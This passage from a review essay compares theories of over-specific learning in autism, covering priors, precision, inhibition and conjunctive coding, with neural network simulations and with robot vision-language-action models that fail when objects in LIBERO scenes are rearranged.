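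*Prediction learning in adults with autism and its molecular correlates* compares results from this task at two levels of difficulty. When a tone predicted the outcome correctly 75% of the time, autistic adults learned the association and updated it when it reversed. In earlier work, where the tone was correct only 62.5% of the time, they learned the association but did not update it. Van de Cruys and colleagues would expect updating to fail in the earlier work because the outcomes were noisier. But participants in the 75% version also knew that the association could change, so either the lower noise or this knowledge could explain why they updated.

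Studies of movement have produced opposite conclusions. In *An examination of active inference in autistic adults using immersive virtual reality*, autistic participants moved and directed their gaze as people usually do in unstable conditions. The researchers took this as support for Lawson and colleagues' claim that autistic people overestimate volatility. *Testing predictive coding theories of autism spectrum disorder* reports that non-autistic people treated volatile conditions as more changeable than stable ones, while autistic people's beliefs about volatility did not adjust. The researchers describe this as the opposite of what Lawson and colleagues claimed. This finding supports the idea that autistic people adjust inflexibly, but counts against a general overestimate of volatility.

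*Predicting emotional valence in autism*, published in July 2026, is the closest follow-up to the 2017 experiment. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and kept the trial structure and the model, but replaced the houses with emotional expressions, so that each tone predicted a happy or a fearful face. They found no credible difference between 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults in how much background change they expected. Sudden increases in uncertainty seemed to affect autistic participants' responses more, but the probability of such a difference was 92.5%, just short of the researchers' 95% threshold.

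The study weakens the 2017 claim but cannot rule it out. The researchers calculated a 94% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, based on 336 trials per person. But the model gives each person only one estimate of expected volatility, and with 22 people per group, the chance of detecting a difference of that size in a single estimate is below 50%. The estimates are also imprecise. When the researchers simulated participants with known beliefs about volatility, the model's estimates of those beliefs had a correlation of only 0.66 with the true values. Small studies using this model, including the original one, could easily disagree by chance.

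### Failed theories or inflexible precision

The evidence against uniformly weak priors in autism is strong. Autistic people use long-standing priors normally in most experiments, and they apply stated probabilities as others do. They also learn averages that bias their perception, sometimes more than other people's. The evidence against sharper senses is almost as strong, since autistic participants were no more accurate than others at judging motion, tilt or touch. Their steady detection thresholds are the main exception.

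The alternative is that autistic people adjust precision less to circumstances. The coin task, both time-order studies and part of the Zurich data support this. The stronger prior in the stable touch experiment is especially valuable evidence because Sapey-Triomphe and colleagues used the theory to predict it beforehand, and the weak-prior account predicts the opposite. But the result comes from only 33 people.

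The evidence modestly favours this second reading. "Inflexible" can mean giving a prior the same weight in every context, being slow to update the prior's average, or holding on to an old rule. Studies that find one of these often find no sign of another. With so many possible signs and such small samples, some would turn up by chance. Fazioli and colleagues also found that autistic adults adjusted normally to changes in base rates and contrast, and Shi and colleagues found normal adjustment to a random sequence.

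These experiments give little support to the argument that autistic brains overfit because they lack regularization, since that argument assumes generally weak priors. Van de Cruys and colleagues' explanation, that inflexible precision makes learning over-specific, remains possible. But none of these experiments checked whether the people who adjusted least also had the most trouble applying what they had learned to something new.

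## Artificial networks built to reproduce autistic learning

Researchers can change one feature of how an artificial network learns, train it from scratch and compare its generalization with that of an unaltered copy. A similar experiment is impossible with a child, who can't be raised twice, once with ordinary expectations and once with weaker ones. Researchers have used network comparisons to test explanations of autism since the 1990s, although two of the proposals below are arguments about networks that involved no simulation.

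### Too many connections or too little learning

According to *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Cohen (1994) built the first neural network model of autism, described in *An Artificial Neural-Network Analog of Learning in Autism*. Studies of brain tissue had suggested that some regions of autistic people's brains have too few or too many connections. Cohen therefore varied the number of hidden units, which lie between a network's input and output. The networks learned to tell autistic children from children with intellectual disability, using features from a diagnostic interview. Cohen chose this task for convenience, and another sorting problem would have served as well.

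Networks with too few connections did poorly on both the training cases and new ones. Those with too many sorted the training cases very well but did worse on new cases, because they relied on details found only in the training set. Training for longer had a similar effect. Cohen likened this to autistic people who discriminate well and manage familiar routines but struggle in new situations. The comparison was qualitative, and no autistic people did the same task.

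Later simulations gave little support to the idea that extra hidden units impair generalization. In 1998 Cohen trained networks to tell happy cartoon faces from sad ones, with some inputs set to random values. These irrelevant inputs badly impaired generalization, but adding hidden units did not. Dovgopoly and Mercado later increased the hidden units in their network from 144 to 216, and it generalized as well as before or slightly better.

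Dovgopoly and Mercado compared their networks' results with children's, which few other modellers have done. The children's data came from an early version of the ghost hunt, with 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children. To avoid tailoring a network to the data, Dovgopoly and Mercado used one that other researchers had designed to model a disorder of visual perception. After 15 passes through the training shapes, the network accepted new shapes at about the same rates as the typically developing children. Dovgopoly and Mercado then changed one setting at a time and compared the results with the autistic group's.

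Cutting the learning rate to a tenth gave the best match, with acceptance rates that differed from the children's by 5 percentage points on average. The average difference was 9 points with negative weight decay, 18 when the units separated signal from noise less well, and 19 with extra hidden units.

The best match is therefore a network that has learned too little, which is a different problem from Cohen's overfitting. It trained for the same 15 passes as the normal network but changed its weights a tenth as fast. With enough further training, it could learn to classify the shapes properly, which fits reports that some autistic people need longer to learn such categories.

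None of the four changes reproduced the autistic children's responses to the prototype. As a group, the children accepted it less often than some distorted versions of it, whereas the altered networks accepted it 22 points too often on average. To find out why, Dovgopoly and Mercado fed each child's test results into a self-organizing map, a network that places similar cases near one another without being given any categories. They used the map only to sort the results, not to simulate learning. It showed that eleven autistic children generalized like the typically developing children and nine hardly generalized at all. Averaging these two groups had produced the lower acceptance of the prototype.

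To simulate the nine children, the researchers trained 100 networks with an even lower learning rate and selected the nine that best matched individual children. The average of these nine fitted closely, but this is a lenient test because slow-learning networks depend heavily on their random starting weights, so some of the 100 will resemble almost any child. Dovgopoly and Mercado acknowledge that the networks vary too much to predict how a small group of such children would perform. Their model also doesn't explain why only some autistic children would learn slowly.

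### Responding only to whole combinations

*The Basis of Hyperspecificity in Autism* (McClelland, 2000) proposed that over-specific learning in autism comes from how the brain represents what it learns about. When two inputs activate some of the same units, whatever a network learns about one partly carries over to the other. This helps it recognize a new kind of bird, but causes confusion when two people look alike and have different names.

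A network can reduce the overlap through conjunctive coding, in which a unit responds only to a particular combination of features. In McClelland's example, a red square and a red circle share the unit for red. A second layer has one unit for each pair of features. Suppose every active feature sends a signal of 1, and a pair unit needs a total of 2 to fire:

| Unit | When a red square appears | When a red circle appears |
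|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Square | 1 | 0 |
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Red and square | receives 2, fires | receives 1, stays silent |
| Red and circle | receives 1, stays silent | receives 2, fires |

The two objects share one of their two active features but no active pair unit. Suppose the network has to press a left key for the red square and a right key for the red circle. If it learns from the feature units, with each active feature contributing 0.5 to the response, the red square activates the left key with strength 1 and the right key with strength 0.5, because red is linked to both. If it learns from the pair units, the red square activates the left key with strength 1 and the right key with strength 0.

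The drawback is that what the pair units learn doesn't carry over to other stimuli. If the network has learned only about the red square, a red circle will produce half the response through the feature units and none through the pair units.

McClelland applies this to an autistic boy who needed the toilet at a birthday party. The toilet looked different from the one at home, and he apparently didn't recognize it. He refused to use it, so somebody had to take him home. McClelland imagines that the bathroom at home had a toilet, a sink, green walls, a black and white tiled floor and a shower curtain with a map of the world. Only the toilet and the sink had counterparts at the party.

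If each of the five features has its own unit, the party bathroom activates two of the five units that the boy associates with using the toilet. If each pair of features has its own unit, the party bathroom activates only one of the ten units that the home bathroom does, the one for toilet and sink. A unit that needs all five features would not respond. Visiting more bathrooms would help a child who learns from separate features, because the toilet would be there each time while the walls and curtains changed. A child with a unit for each complete bathroom would have to start again in every new one.

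Some conjunctive coding is necessary, since a toilet is a combination of parts. McClelland thinks the brain normally learns which combinations are worth representing. He describes a network that learned facts about plants and animals, such as "a robin can fly". At first it represented all the plants and animals similarly, but it then separated plants from animals, and later trees from flowers and birds from fish. A new fact about robins would therefore carry over to canaries but not to oaks. He suggests that in autism, a subtle change in the brain's networks may make them favour combinations too strongly, especially in areas that represent concepts.

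McClelland calls the idea preliminary, and he didn't simulate it or compare it with data. The boy's refusal is also ambiguous, since he may have disliked the strange bathroom. But as an explanation of over-specific generalization, the idea has an advantage over weak priors because it specifies what fails to carry over and why. It predicts that a changed scene will produce little or no learned response. The robot arm instead carried out the learned response at full strength in the wrong place, reaching for the bottle's old position.

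### Lookup tables and interpolation

Qian and Lipkin (2011), in *A learning-style theory for understanding autistic behaviors*, make a related proposal about continuous features. They contrast lookup-table learning, which stores each example exactly, with interpolation, which fits a trend to the examples and uses it to fill the gaps between them. They suggest that autistic brains lean towards the first style and other brains towards the second, to degrees that vary between people and between systems in one brain.

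The difference could come from how widely neurons are tuned, meaning how far an input can be from a neuron's preferred value and still affect it. Suppose a learner is taught to respond with 1 at positions 0 and 10 on a scale, and stores each example with a bell-shaped bump. The learner can respond perfectly at both positions whether the bumps are wide or narrow, but its response at position 5 depends on their width. If the bumps have a standard deviation of 5, they overlap, and the response there is about 1.07. If they have a standard deviation of 1, it is almost zero.

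With narrow bumps, learning a new example hardly disturbs the old ones. Qian and Lipkin's ideal task for a lookup table is memorizing a phone book, where a person's number can't be predicted from the entries before and after it. Their example of a bad task is greeting a friend. People generally hug or shake hands, but how tightly depends on the occasion, and a list of past greetings won't contain the present one.

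They also use a result about how accurately a group of neurons can represent something. The information in the group's activity is proportional to w^(d − 2), where w is the tuning width and d is the number of features the neurons jointly represent. Narrower tuning increases the information from each responding neuron, which is proportional to w^(−2), but reduces the number of neurons that respond, which is proportional to w^d. With one feature, halving the width doubles the information. With two features it makes no difference, and with five it cuts the information to an eighth. Narrow tuning should therefore help with simple judgments, such as the tilt of a line, and hinder complex ones, such as recognizing a face.

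Qian and Lipkin reject overfitting as an explanation of autism. They argue that more examples correct overfitting, so a learner with excess capacity should eventually outperform other people at complex tasks, and autistic people don't seem to. An overfitted curve also changes when new examples arrive, which is hard to reconcile with the excellent memory for unrelated facts found in autism. Finally, they consider the loss of generalization in Cohen's simulations too small to account for severe autism.

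The first argument needs qualifying because more examples also fill the gaps in a lookup table, but the number required grows rapidly with the number of features. If a narrow bump covers a tenth of each feature's range, ten examples cover one feature, but covering every combination of five features takes 100,000. A lookup learner could therefore catch up on simple tasks but never on complex ones.

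Like McClelland's, this theory is qualitative, and Qian and Lipkin ran no simulation. They list many autistic behaviours that the theory might explain, from good absolute pitch to trouble interpreting where someone is looking. The list shows the theory's range but is weak support for it, since they knew about the behaviours beforehand.

### More inhibition or less

Other models change how strongly neurons suppress one another. *Two lectures on autism* (Gustafsson, 2004) draws on Gustafsson's 1997 theory that autism results from inadequate feature maps in the cortex. A feature map is an arrangement of neurons in which neighbours respond to similar things. In the artificial version, a self-organizing map, each unit excites its close neighbours and inhibits those further away. Gustafsson proposed that in autism the inhibition outweighs the excitation. The units would then specialize in narrower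 features and discriminate more finely, but the map would take longer to form and might break into fragments. With even more inhibition, the map would become unstable and discriminate worse. Gustafsson compared these predictions with what is known about autistic perception only in general terms, and did not fit the model to data.

A later simulation by Gustafsson and Papliński produced narrow learning through the examples the map took in, without changing the inhibition. The map received speech sounds from two "dialects" of 30 sounds each. A map that preferred familiar input learned the less variable dialect precisely and neglected the other, while a map that was slow to switch its attention to new input still learned both. Adjusting how often each dialect occurred, in response to the map's progress, counteracted the preference.

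In 2015 Nagai and colleagues varied the strength of inhibition in a network that recognized digits and showed it a large 2 made of small 3s. The normal network detected both digits but favoured the large 2. With moderately more inhibition it favoured the small 3s, which resembles the attention to detail reported in autistic people. With less inhibition it could no longer tell digits apart.

*A computational perspective on autism* (Rosenberg et al., 2015) proposes the opposite change. Its model uses divisive normalization, which divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of its neighbours. For example, if the response is the neuron's own input divided by 1 plus the neighbours' activity, an input of 10 and neighbouring activity of 9 give a response of 1. Making the scene twice as bright doubles both the input and the neighbours' activity, but raises the response only to 1.05. If the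 neighbours' influence is halved, the responses to the two scenes become 1.82 and 2.00. The neuron then responds more strongly overall, and the change in brightness raises its response by about 10% instead of 5%.

In simulations, reducing this kind of inhibition reproduced several perceptual differences reported in autism. It also changed how much past experience influenced the interpretation of new input, as the Bayesian theories propose. But the model concerns perception and doesn't show a network learning a task and failing to transfer what it learned.

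Researchers have since tested the model on people, with mostly unfavourable results. *Intact perceptual bias in autism contradicts the decreased normalization model* reports that autistic and non-autistic people share a perceptual bias, although the model predicts a difference. *Autistic adults show preserved normalisation of sensory responses in gaze processing* simulated how reduced normalization would change how people adapt to seeing eyes turned to one side, then found that autistic adults adapted as strongly as non-autistic adults. *Weaker neural suppression in autism* does find that neurons suppress one another less in autistic people. But it notes that Rosenberg and colleagues' model predicts better motion perception in autism, which only some experiments have found, and it considers a rival explanation in which neurons gather excitation from a larger area.

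### A network that memorizes sequences

The predictive-coding models bear most directly on the dispute about priors. Ahmadi and Tani's *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition* describes a recurrent network, one whose activity at each moment depends on its activity the moment before. At each step the network forms a prior over its own next internal state, based on what has happened so far. It also forms a posterior, an interpretation that takes the actual data into account. Training maximizes:

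fit to the data − w × mismatch between posterior and prior

The setting w, which Ahmadi and Tani call the meta-prior, determines how much the mismatch counts. If the prior and posterior are bell curves with the same variance, the mismatch is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. For a distance of 1, the mismatch is 0.5 if the variance is 1 and 50 if the variance is 0.01. A very precise prediction therefore incurs a large penalty when it is wrong but none when it is right. Training with a high w strongly favors getting every prediction right, which the network can do on a fixed set of training sequences by memorizing them.

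In the first experiment, the network learned from ten sequences of 24 digits. Each sequence repeated a three-digit pattern of a 1, a 0, and a random digit that had a 70% chance of being 1. Given only the learned starting state for a sequence, the network with the highest w reproduced an average of 22 digits before its first error, including the random ones. Its prior had a variance close to zero, and Ahmadi and Tani describe this as rote learning. When it ran freely, its output looked random because it was chaotic, following a fixed rule without ever settling into a repeating pattern, but the sequences had the wrong statistics. An intermediate w matched the statistics of the training data best by far, and the prior of that network was broad only where the next digit really was random. With the lowest w, the network was uncertain everywhere and made errors even in the fixed part of the pattern.

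The second experiment used sequences of hand-drawn circles, figures of eight and triangles. For each setting, the researchers trained one network on 16 sequences of 400 steps. They then gave it the first half of 32 new sequences and had it predict which shapes would follow.

| Setting of w (in thousandths) | Steps of a training sequence reproduced before diverging | Next shape correct | Next three shapes correct |
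|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 343 | 26 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
| 0.25 | 103 | 32 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 26 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

The network with the highest w memorized best but generalized worse than the network with the middle value of w. Its poorer generalization occurred with priors that were too precise, which conflicts with the weak-prior account but fits Van de Cruys and colleagues' theory.

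The network with the lowest w, at the other end of the scale, corresponds to the weak-prior account. It followed the sequence it was observing more accurately than the middle network did, but its prior had learned almost nothing and its predictions were poor. This resembles a person who perceives the present accurately but has little idea what comes next. The network also generalized badly, and it did far worse on three-shape predictions than the network that memorized. But this was not because it had learned its examples too specifically, so weak priors in this model don't lead to rote learning.

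A difference in design can explain why Ahmadi and Tani's 2017 model linked autism to low values of its setting instead. The prior was fixed in that model, so a heavy penalty for departing from it kept the network's interpretations broad and noisy, which prevented memorization. The later model learns its prior, so the prior and the interpretation can both become extremely precise and still agree.

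The second experiment provides modest evidence, since it used one network per setting and the difference between 13 and 19 correct sequences out of 32 could partly be luck. The new sequences also followed the same rules as the training sequences, so the experiment did not test a changed arrangement. Ahmadi and Tani state that their network is not a model of the brain. They drew the parallel with autism afterwards, from published theories, and did not compare the network with autistic people.

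### A network that draws

Philippsen and Nagai (2020), in *Deficits in Prediction Ability Trigger Asymmetries in Behavior and Internal Representation*, varied reliance on predictions directly. Their recurrent network learned to draw ellipses and figures of eight in four positions: left, right, top and bottom. At each step it received a blend of the pen's true position and its own prediction:

input = χ × true position + (1 − χ) × prediction

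The setting χ (chi) works like the weight K in the lamp example, except that Philippsen and Nagai kept it constant throughout training. They trained ten networks at each value from 0.1 to 1.

All the networks learned to draw well except those with χ below 0.3. The researchers examined the activity of the 70 units inside each network. They counted this internal representation as good if drawings in the same position produced similar activity and drawings in different positions produced different activity. The representation was best at a χ of 0.4 and worse towards both ends. At a χ of 1, the networks drew well but their representations of different drawings overlapped too much.

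Next, the researchers trained networks on seven of the eight drawings and tested them on the remaining one, a figure of eight at the bottom. The networks had already drawn that shape elsewhere and an ellipse in that position, so the test combined a familiar shape with a familiar place. Of the simulations described here, this comes closest to a rearranged scene. Networks with χ between 0.3 and 0.7 made the smallest errors. However, each network first had 5,000 rounds to adjust its starting state to the new figure, and then had to predict only one step ahead while receiving the true position.

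The result at a χ of 1 agrees with the weak-prior account, since a network that ignored its own predictions during training performed well on familiar drawings but generalized less well. The result at low χ goes against that account, because strong reliance on predictions also impaired generalization. Training compared the network's prediction with the blended signal, and at a χ of 0.1 an error of 10 counted as an error of 1, so the network mostly confirmed its own predictions and learned little.

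Philippsen and Nagai suggest that autism may have two broad forms, one with too little reliance on predictions and one with too much. This could explain why some autistic people draw with great realism while others struggle with handwriting. They call the idea speculation and did not set out to reproduce human data. The idea would also be hard to refute unless it predicted who will deviate in which direction, because a theory that allows deviations in both directions can fit most findings.

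A second setting made the network over- or underestimate the noise in its input. Networks that underestimated the noise, and so treated their input as more precise than it was, generalized better than those that overestimated it. The high-precision account would predict the opposite. Philippsen and Nagai caution that the result may not hold for more complex kinds of noise. The networks also trained with the altered setting, so they may have learned to compensate for it.

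Their measure of representation quality also has limits. It correlated only weakly with how well a network generalized (0.13 for χ and 0.23 for the noise setting, neither statistically significant). It also gives higher scores to networks that group drawings by position, which suits this task, but a robot that has to recognize a bottle wherever it stands needs to group by identity.

### Sufficient causes and actual causes

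A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern of behaviour. In Ahmadi and Tani's network, strong priors occurred together with poor generalization, so poor generalization is not necessarily a sign of weak priors. A simulation can also show that a proposed cause is not enough, as happened with extra hidden units.

These networks can't show that the mechanism operates in people, because too many different changes have similar effects. One model supports strong inhibition as the mechanism, and another supports weak inhibition. *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes a robot, built by Idei and colleagues, that froze or repeated its movements whether it overestimated or underestimated the precision of its senses. When Philippsen and Nagai made the same change during training instead of afterwards, their networks still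 drew normally. A model that leaves out development can therefore misrepresent the effects of a lifelong difference.

Dovgopoly and Mercado used two models to predict the results of an experiment that nobody has run yet, and the predictions differ enough that the experiment could help distinguish the models. Children would train on the prototype alone, with random shapes for contrast. If autistic children learn slowly, they should accept heavily distorted ghosts more readily than other children, but if their learning resembles negative weight decay, they should reject even slightly distorted ones.

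The simulations are equally weak evidence about why networks trained for other purposes fail. In most of these models, a researcher deliberately impaired generalization by choosing a particular setting. Nobody strengthened the inhibition in the robot arm's network or raised its w, and a network with ordinary settings could fail in the same way if the bottle was always in one place during training. To claim that conjunctive coding was responsible, for example, researchers would have to find units in the trained network that respond to the bottle only in its usual place, and show that changing those units changes where the arm reaches.

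## Tests of artificial networks on rearranged scenes

Researchers have since tested dozens of models, including the one controlling the robot arm that closed its gripper on empty air, on two altered versions of LIBERO from 2025, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. The original tasks no longer distinguish well between these models. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) lists three that succeed more than 99% of the time. Many models that are almost perfect on the original tasks fail on the altered versions.

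Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time, such as the camera's position or the wording of the instruction, and tested ten models. These are the success rates of three of them, in percent:

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction rewritten | Background changed | Objects added or target moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
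| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 77.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Without the wrist camera, its success rate after a change of viewpoint was 16.8%.

The last column looks more reassuring than it should because it combines two kinds of change. Adding objects made little difference to the success of π0 and four other models, but moving the target reduced it sharply.

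LIBERO-PRO contains a harsher test. Singh and Kanjilal point out that it tests position in two ways. One shifts the target by a set distance, but it covers only ten tasks and doesn't count towards the leaderboard. The other covers all 40 tasks and swaps the requested object with another, so the arm finds something to grasp at the old spot. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the model π0.5 succeeded in 86% of LIBERO-Plus's changed layouts but only 32% of LIBERO-PRO's swaps. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 73% and 9%, respectively.

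Scores on the follow-up benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) also tend to be either high or zero. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored above 80% for 11 of 22 kinds of change and zero for 7.

### How the newest models perform

Progress since 2025 has been uneven. π0.5 dropped from 96.9% on the original tasks to 20.8% when objects swapped places. On the same test, the model in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) averages 42%, and the model in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) averages 39%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus but notes that its method does not by itself solve large rearrangements.

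The model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes out its reasoning before every movement and learned by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. Its success rate on the original tasks is 74.4%, lower than π0.5's, but it drops much less when objects trade places (to 57.5%) or when the instruction names a new task in a familiar scene (to 57.4%). The model differs from π0.5 in both training and reasoning, so the comparison can't show which difference makes it more robust. Reasoning clearly matters on the original tasks, where success fell to 21.9% when the model reasoned only briefly.

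The best result comes from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), it succeeded in 786 of 800 LIBERO-PRO episodes with either swapped objects or a new task. It had help, including a tool that converts a point in the camera image into a position in the scene. With the simpler interface that Tang and colleagues used, it scored 80.6% on the original tasks. Still, only some neural networks now fail when objects move, mostly those that learned from a few dozen demonstrations in a fixed layout.

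Scores on new instructions vary widely between laboratories. For π0.5, Zhou and colleagues found an average of 0.75% (as summarized by Tang and colleagues), Wu and colleagues about 25%, and Zhang and colleagues 30%. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) had to correct how the benchmark delivers instructions to the model, so some of the lowest scores may come from models that never received the new instruction.

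Success rates also don't show how a model succeeded. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode with a moved camera in which π0.5 dropped a bowl and picked it up again before putting it on a plate as asked.

### Replayed movements

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the 2025 models had memorized movements. When they replaced an instruction with "xxx", the robot arm made nearly the same movement as before. Fei and colleagues found that, on tasks that involve picking up a single object, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and it tended to carry out the original task.

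Rote replay would also explain some apparent successes. As Wu and colleagues point out, a repeated movement still works if only the colour of the bottle or the wording of the request has changed. Chen and colleagues therefore separate changes that require a different movement from changes that don't. Both models they tested did worse on every test that required a different movement than on any test that didn't.

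Chen and colleagues examined what π0.5 did in 381 altered episodes. In 69% of them it carried out a familiar behaviour, usually the task it had learned in that scene and sometimes another trained task. It moved without any coherent plan in only 4%. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and then shifted them as well, the arm went to the wrong object in all nine episodes, but the model used its cameras to adjust to that object's exact position. A fixed sequence of movements could not make that adjustment, so "replay" is not quite the right word.

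Zhang and colleagues studied how six models choose the target. Three of them, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the place that the scene's original task required, regardless of the instruction. π0 and two related models responded to the instruction, but mostly went to where the requested object had stood during training.

The researchers then examined the models' attention, the set of weights that determines how much one part of the input affects the processing of another. In π0.5, attention from the object's name shifted to the object's new position in the image, although the arm usually went to the old one. In π0, attention did not shift. π0 therefore seems to lack the information it needs to reach the new position, whereas π0.5 has that information but makes the same error.

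In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement through the image, by marking the named object there, or directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, in 200 episodes with swapped objects:

| Condition | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Both routes open | 29 of 200 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

The direct route therefore directs the arm towards the object's old position, while the route through the image directs it towards the object. In the original layout both routes lead to the same place, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. The rise from 29 to 64 is the more convincing result, since damaging a network rarely improves it. The fall to zero could partly reflect general disruption, because earlier work found that blocking the exchange between image and instruction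 can impair performance even in familiar scenes. All 200 episodes come from five tasks.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the internal state that π0.5 uses to choose its movements with the state from a different task. The gripper then ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. This shows that the state helps determine the target, but it doesn't show conjunctive coding, because the researchers replaced the whole state at once instead of examining single units.

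### Earlier tests in games and photographs

Researchers had seen related failures years before. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin through computer-generated levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and a gap remained even after 16,000. The next year, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, they extended the test to 16 games and found that agents could need as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

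By comparison, each LIBERO task has essentially one level. Chen and colleagues varied the training data from a quarter of the LIBERO demonstrations to all of them. Even with all of them, success with swapped objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks, as one would expect based on the two-cue learner.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of some photographs and pasted them into others, such as an elephant into a living room. As they slid the elephant across the picture, object detectors sometimes missed it or labelled it as something else. The detectors also lost or relabelled other objects in the room, including some far from the elephant. The pasted object had unnatural edges and lighting, so its unusual position may not explain the whole effect.

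### Networks that ignore arrangement

Image classifiers can also be insensitive to how a picture is arranged. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built a network that examines small patches of a photograph, 33 pixels across, and adds up the evidence from each. It ignores where the patches were, so shuffling them would not change its answer. The correct category was still among its top five guesses for 87.6% of photographs. An ordinary classifier also recognized most photographs after the researchers scrambled their overall layout but kept the local textures.

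Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed people and networks a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually called it a cat, while standard networks usually called it an elephant. Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened the case for a texture bias. They removed one type of information at a time instead of making shape and texture conflict, and found that the networks depended mostly on local shape. Newer designs and training methods reduced that dependence. This result is compatible with Brendel and Bethge's, because local shape is found in small parts of an image.

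Tests with rearranged sentences give similar results. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested models that match pictures to captions. Given a picture of a horse eating grass, a model had to score "the horse is eating the grass" higher than "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, was correct about 59% of the time on a large set of such relations, where guessing would give 50%.

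Experiments with blank and meaningless instructions show that this insensitivity was still common in robot models in 2025. The strongest models of 2026 largely no longer show it in these tests. Some LIBERO instructions identify the target by a relation, such as the bowl next to the cookie box, and a model that ignored relations would be unlikely to succeed in 98% of LIBERO-PRO episodes.

### Why one training method produces both errors

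These errors seem to be opposites. A robot that fails because a bottle has moved appears to care too much about arrangement, and a classifier that accepts shuffled patches appears to care too little. But it helps to ask whether the network's response should have changed:

| Change | Should the response change? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects trade places | Yes, the arm has to go elsewhere | Most arms went to the old place |
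| The instruction names another object | Yes | Three of six models kept to the original place |
| Someone shuffles the patches of a photograph | Yes, the object is no longer intact | The patch-based network's answer stays the same |
| The camera moves | No, the same movement still works | π0's success fell from 94% to 16% |
| Someone pastes an elephant into a room | No, the other objects are still there | Detectors lost or relabelled some of them |

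In its movements, the robot that returns to the old place makes the same kind of mistake as the classifier, because its response stays the same when it should change. The robot's learning is over-specific because its skill doesn't extend to the new layout, but the movement is too general because the robot applies it where it no longer fits. The moved camera and the pasted elephant are clearer examples of excessive sensitivity.

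The usual explanation for both errors is that a network learns only the distinctions its training task rewards. To match a photograph of a horse with its caption, CLIP only has to reject thousands of unrelated captions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain that the words "horse", "eating" and "grass" are enough for this, because the alternatives almost never include a caption with the same words in the wrong order. Likewise, a classifier can often identify an animal from a patch of fur without using the position of its legs.

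For the robots, Chen and colleagues use conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one thing remains once another is known. In LIBERO's demonstrations, the instruction leaves almost no uncertainty about the task, and in three of the four groups of tasks, the layout leaves almost none either. A model can therefore choose the right movement from either cue alone, and training doesn't require it to combine them. Which cue it uses depends on its inductive bias, which could explain why Zhang and colleagues found that some models relied on the scene and others on the instruction.

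The explanation needs two qualifications. First, networks don't always drop what training doesn't reward. π0.5 could still find a moved object in the image, although its robot training on LIBERO never required this. The underlying vision-language model had that ability before any robot training. Second, training never rewarded π0 for being sensitive to the camera's position, but it never penalized that sensitivity either, because the camera never moved. It would be more accurate to say that training doesn't determine how a network responds to changes that are absent from the examples. Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly treats the diversity of training data as a separate influence on generalization, alongside the network's design and the size of its dataset.

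### Local detail and over-specific learning in autism

Autism research has also found skill with local detail and reduced transfer under some conditions, two findings that are easy to confuse. Weak central coherence concerns the skill with detail, and Van de Cruys and colleagues try to derive both findings from high, inflexible precision.

The networks show that relying on local detail doesn't imply sensitivity to rearrangement. Brendel and Bethge's classifier uses only local detail, so rearranging a picture doesn't disrupt its classification. A person who perceived a room this way would not notice that a chair had moved, but Kanner's patient with the bookshelf did notice such changes. Autistic people can also attend to the whole when asked, which the classifier can't do.

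Kourkoulou and colleagues did find a connection in people, since autistic participants had trouble adapting after repeated layouts had drawn their attention to one part of the display. The trouble may have come from tying a detail to a place. A classifier that keeps the details but discards their places is a poor model of that. The robot arm is a closer model because it ties an object to a place, but no evidence suggests that unusual attention to detail is the reason.

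### What a test of precision would need

None of these tests measures precision. The closest is the work on π0.5, in which two influences compete over where the arm goes. Zhang and colleagues used their finding to adjust the two influences without retraining the model:

new movement = original movement + a × (effect of the image route) − b × (effect of the direct route)

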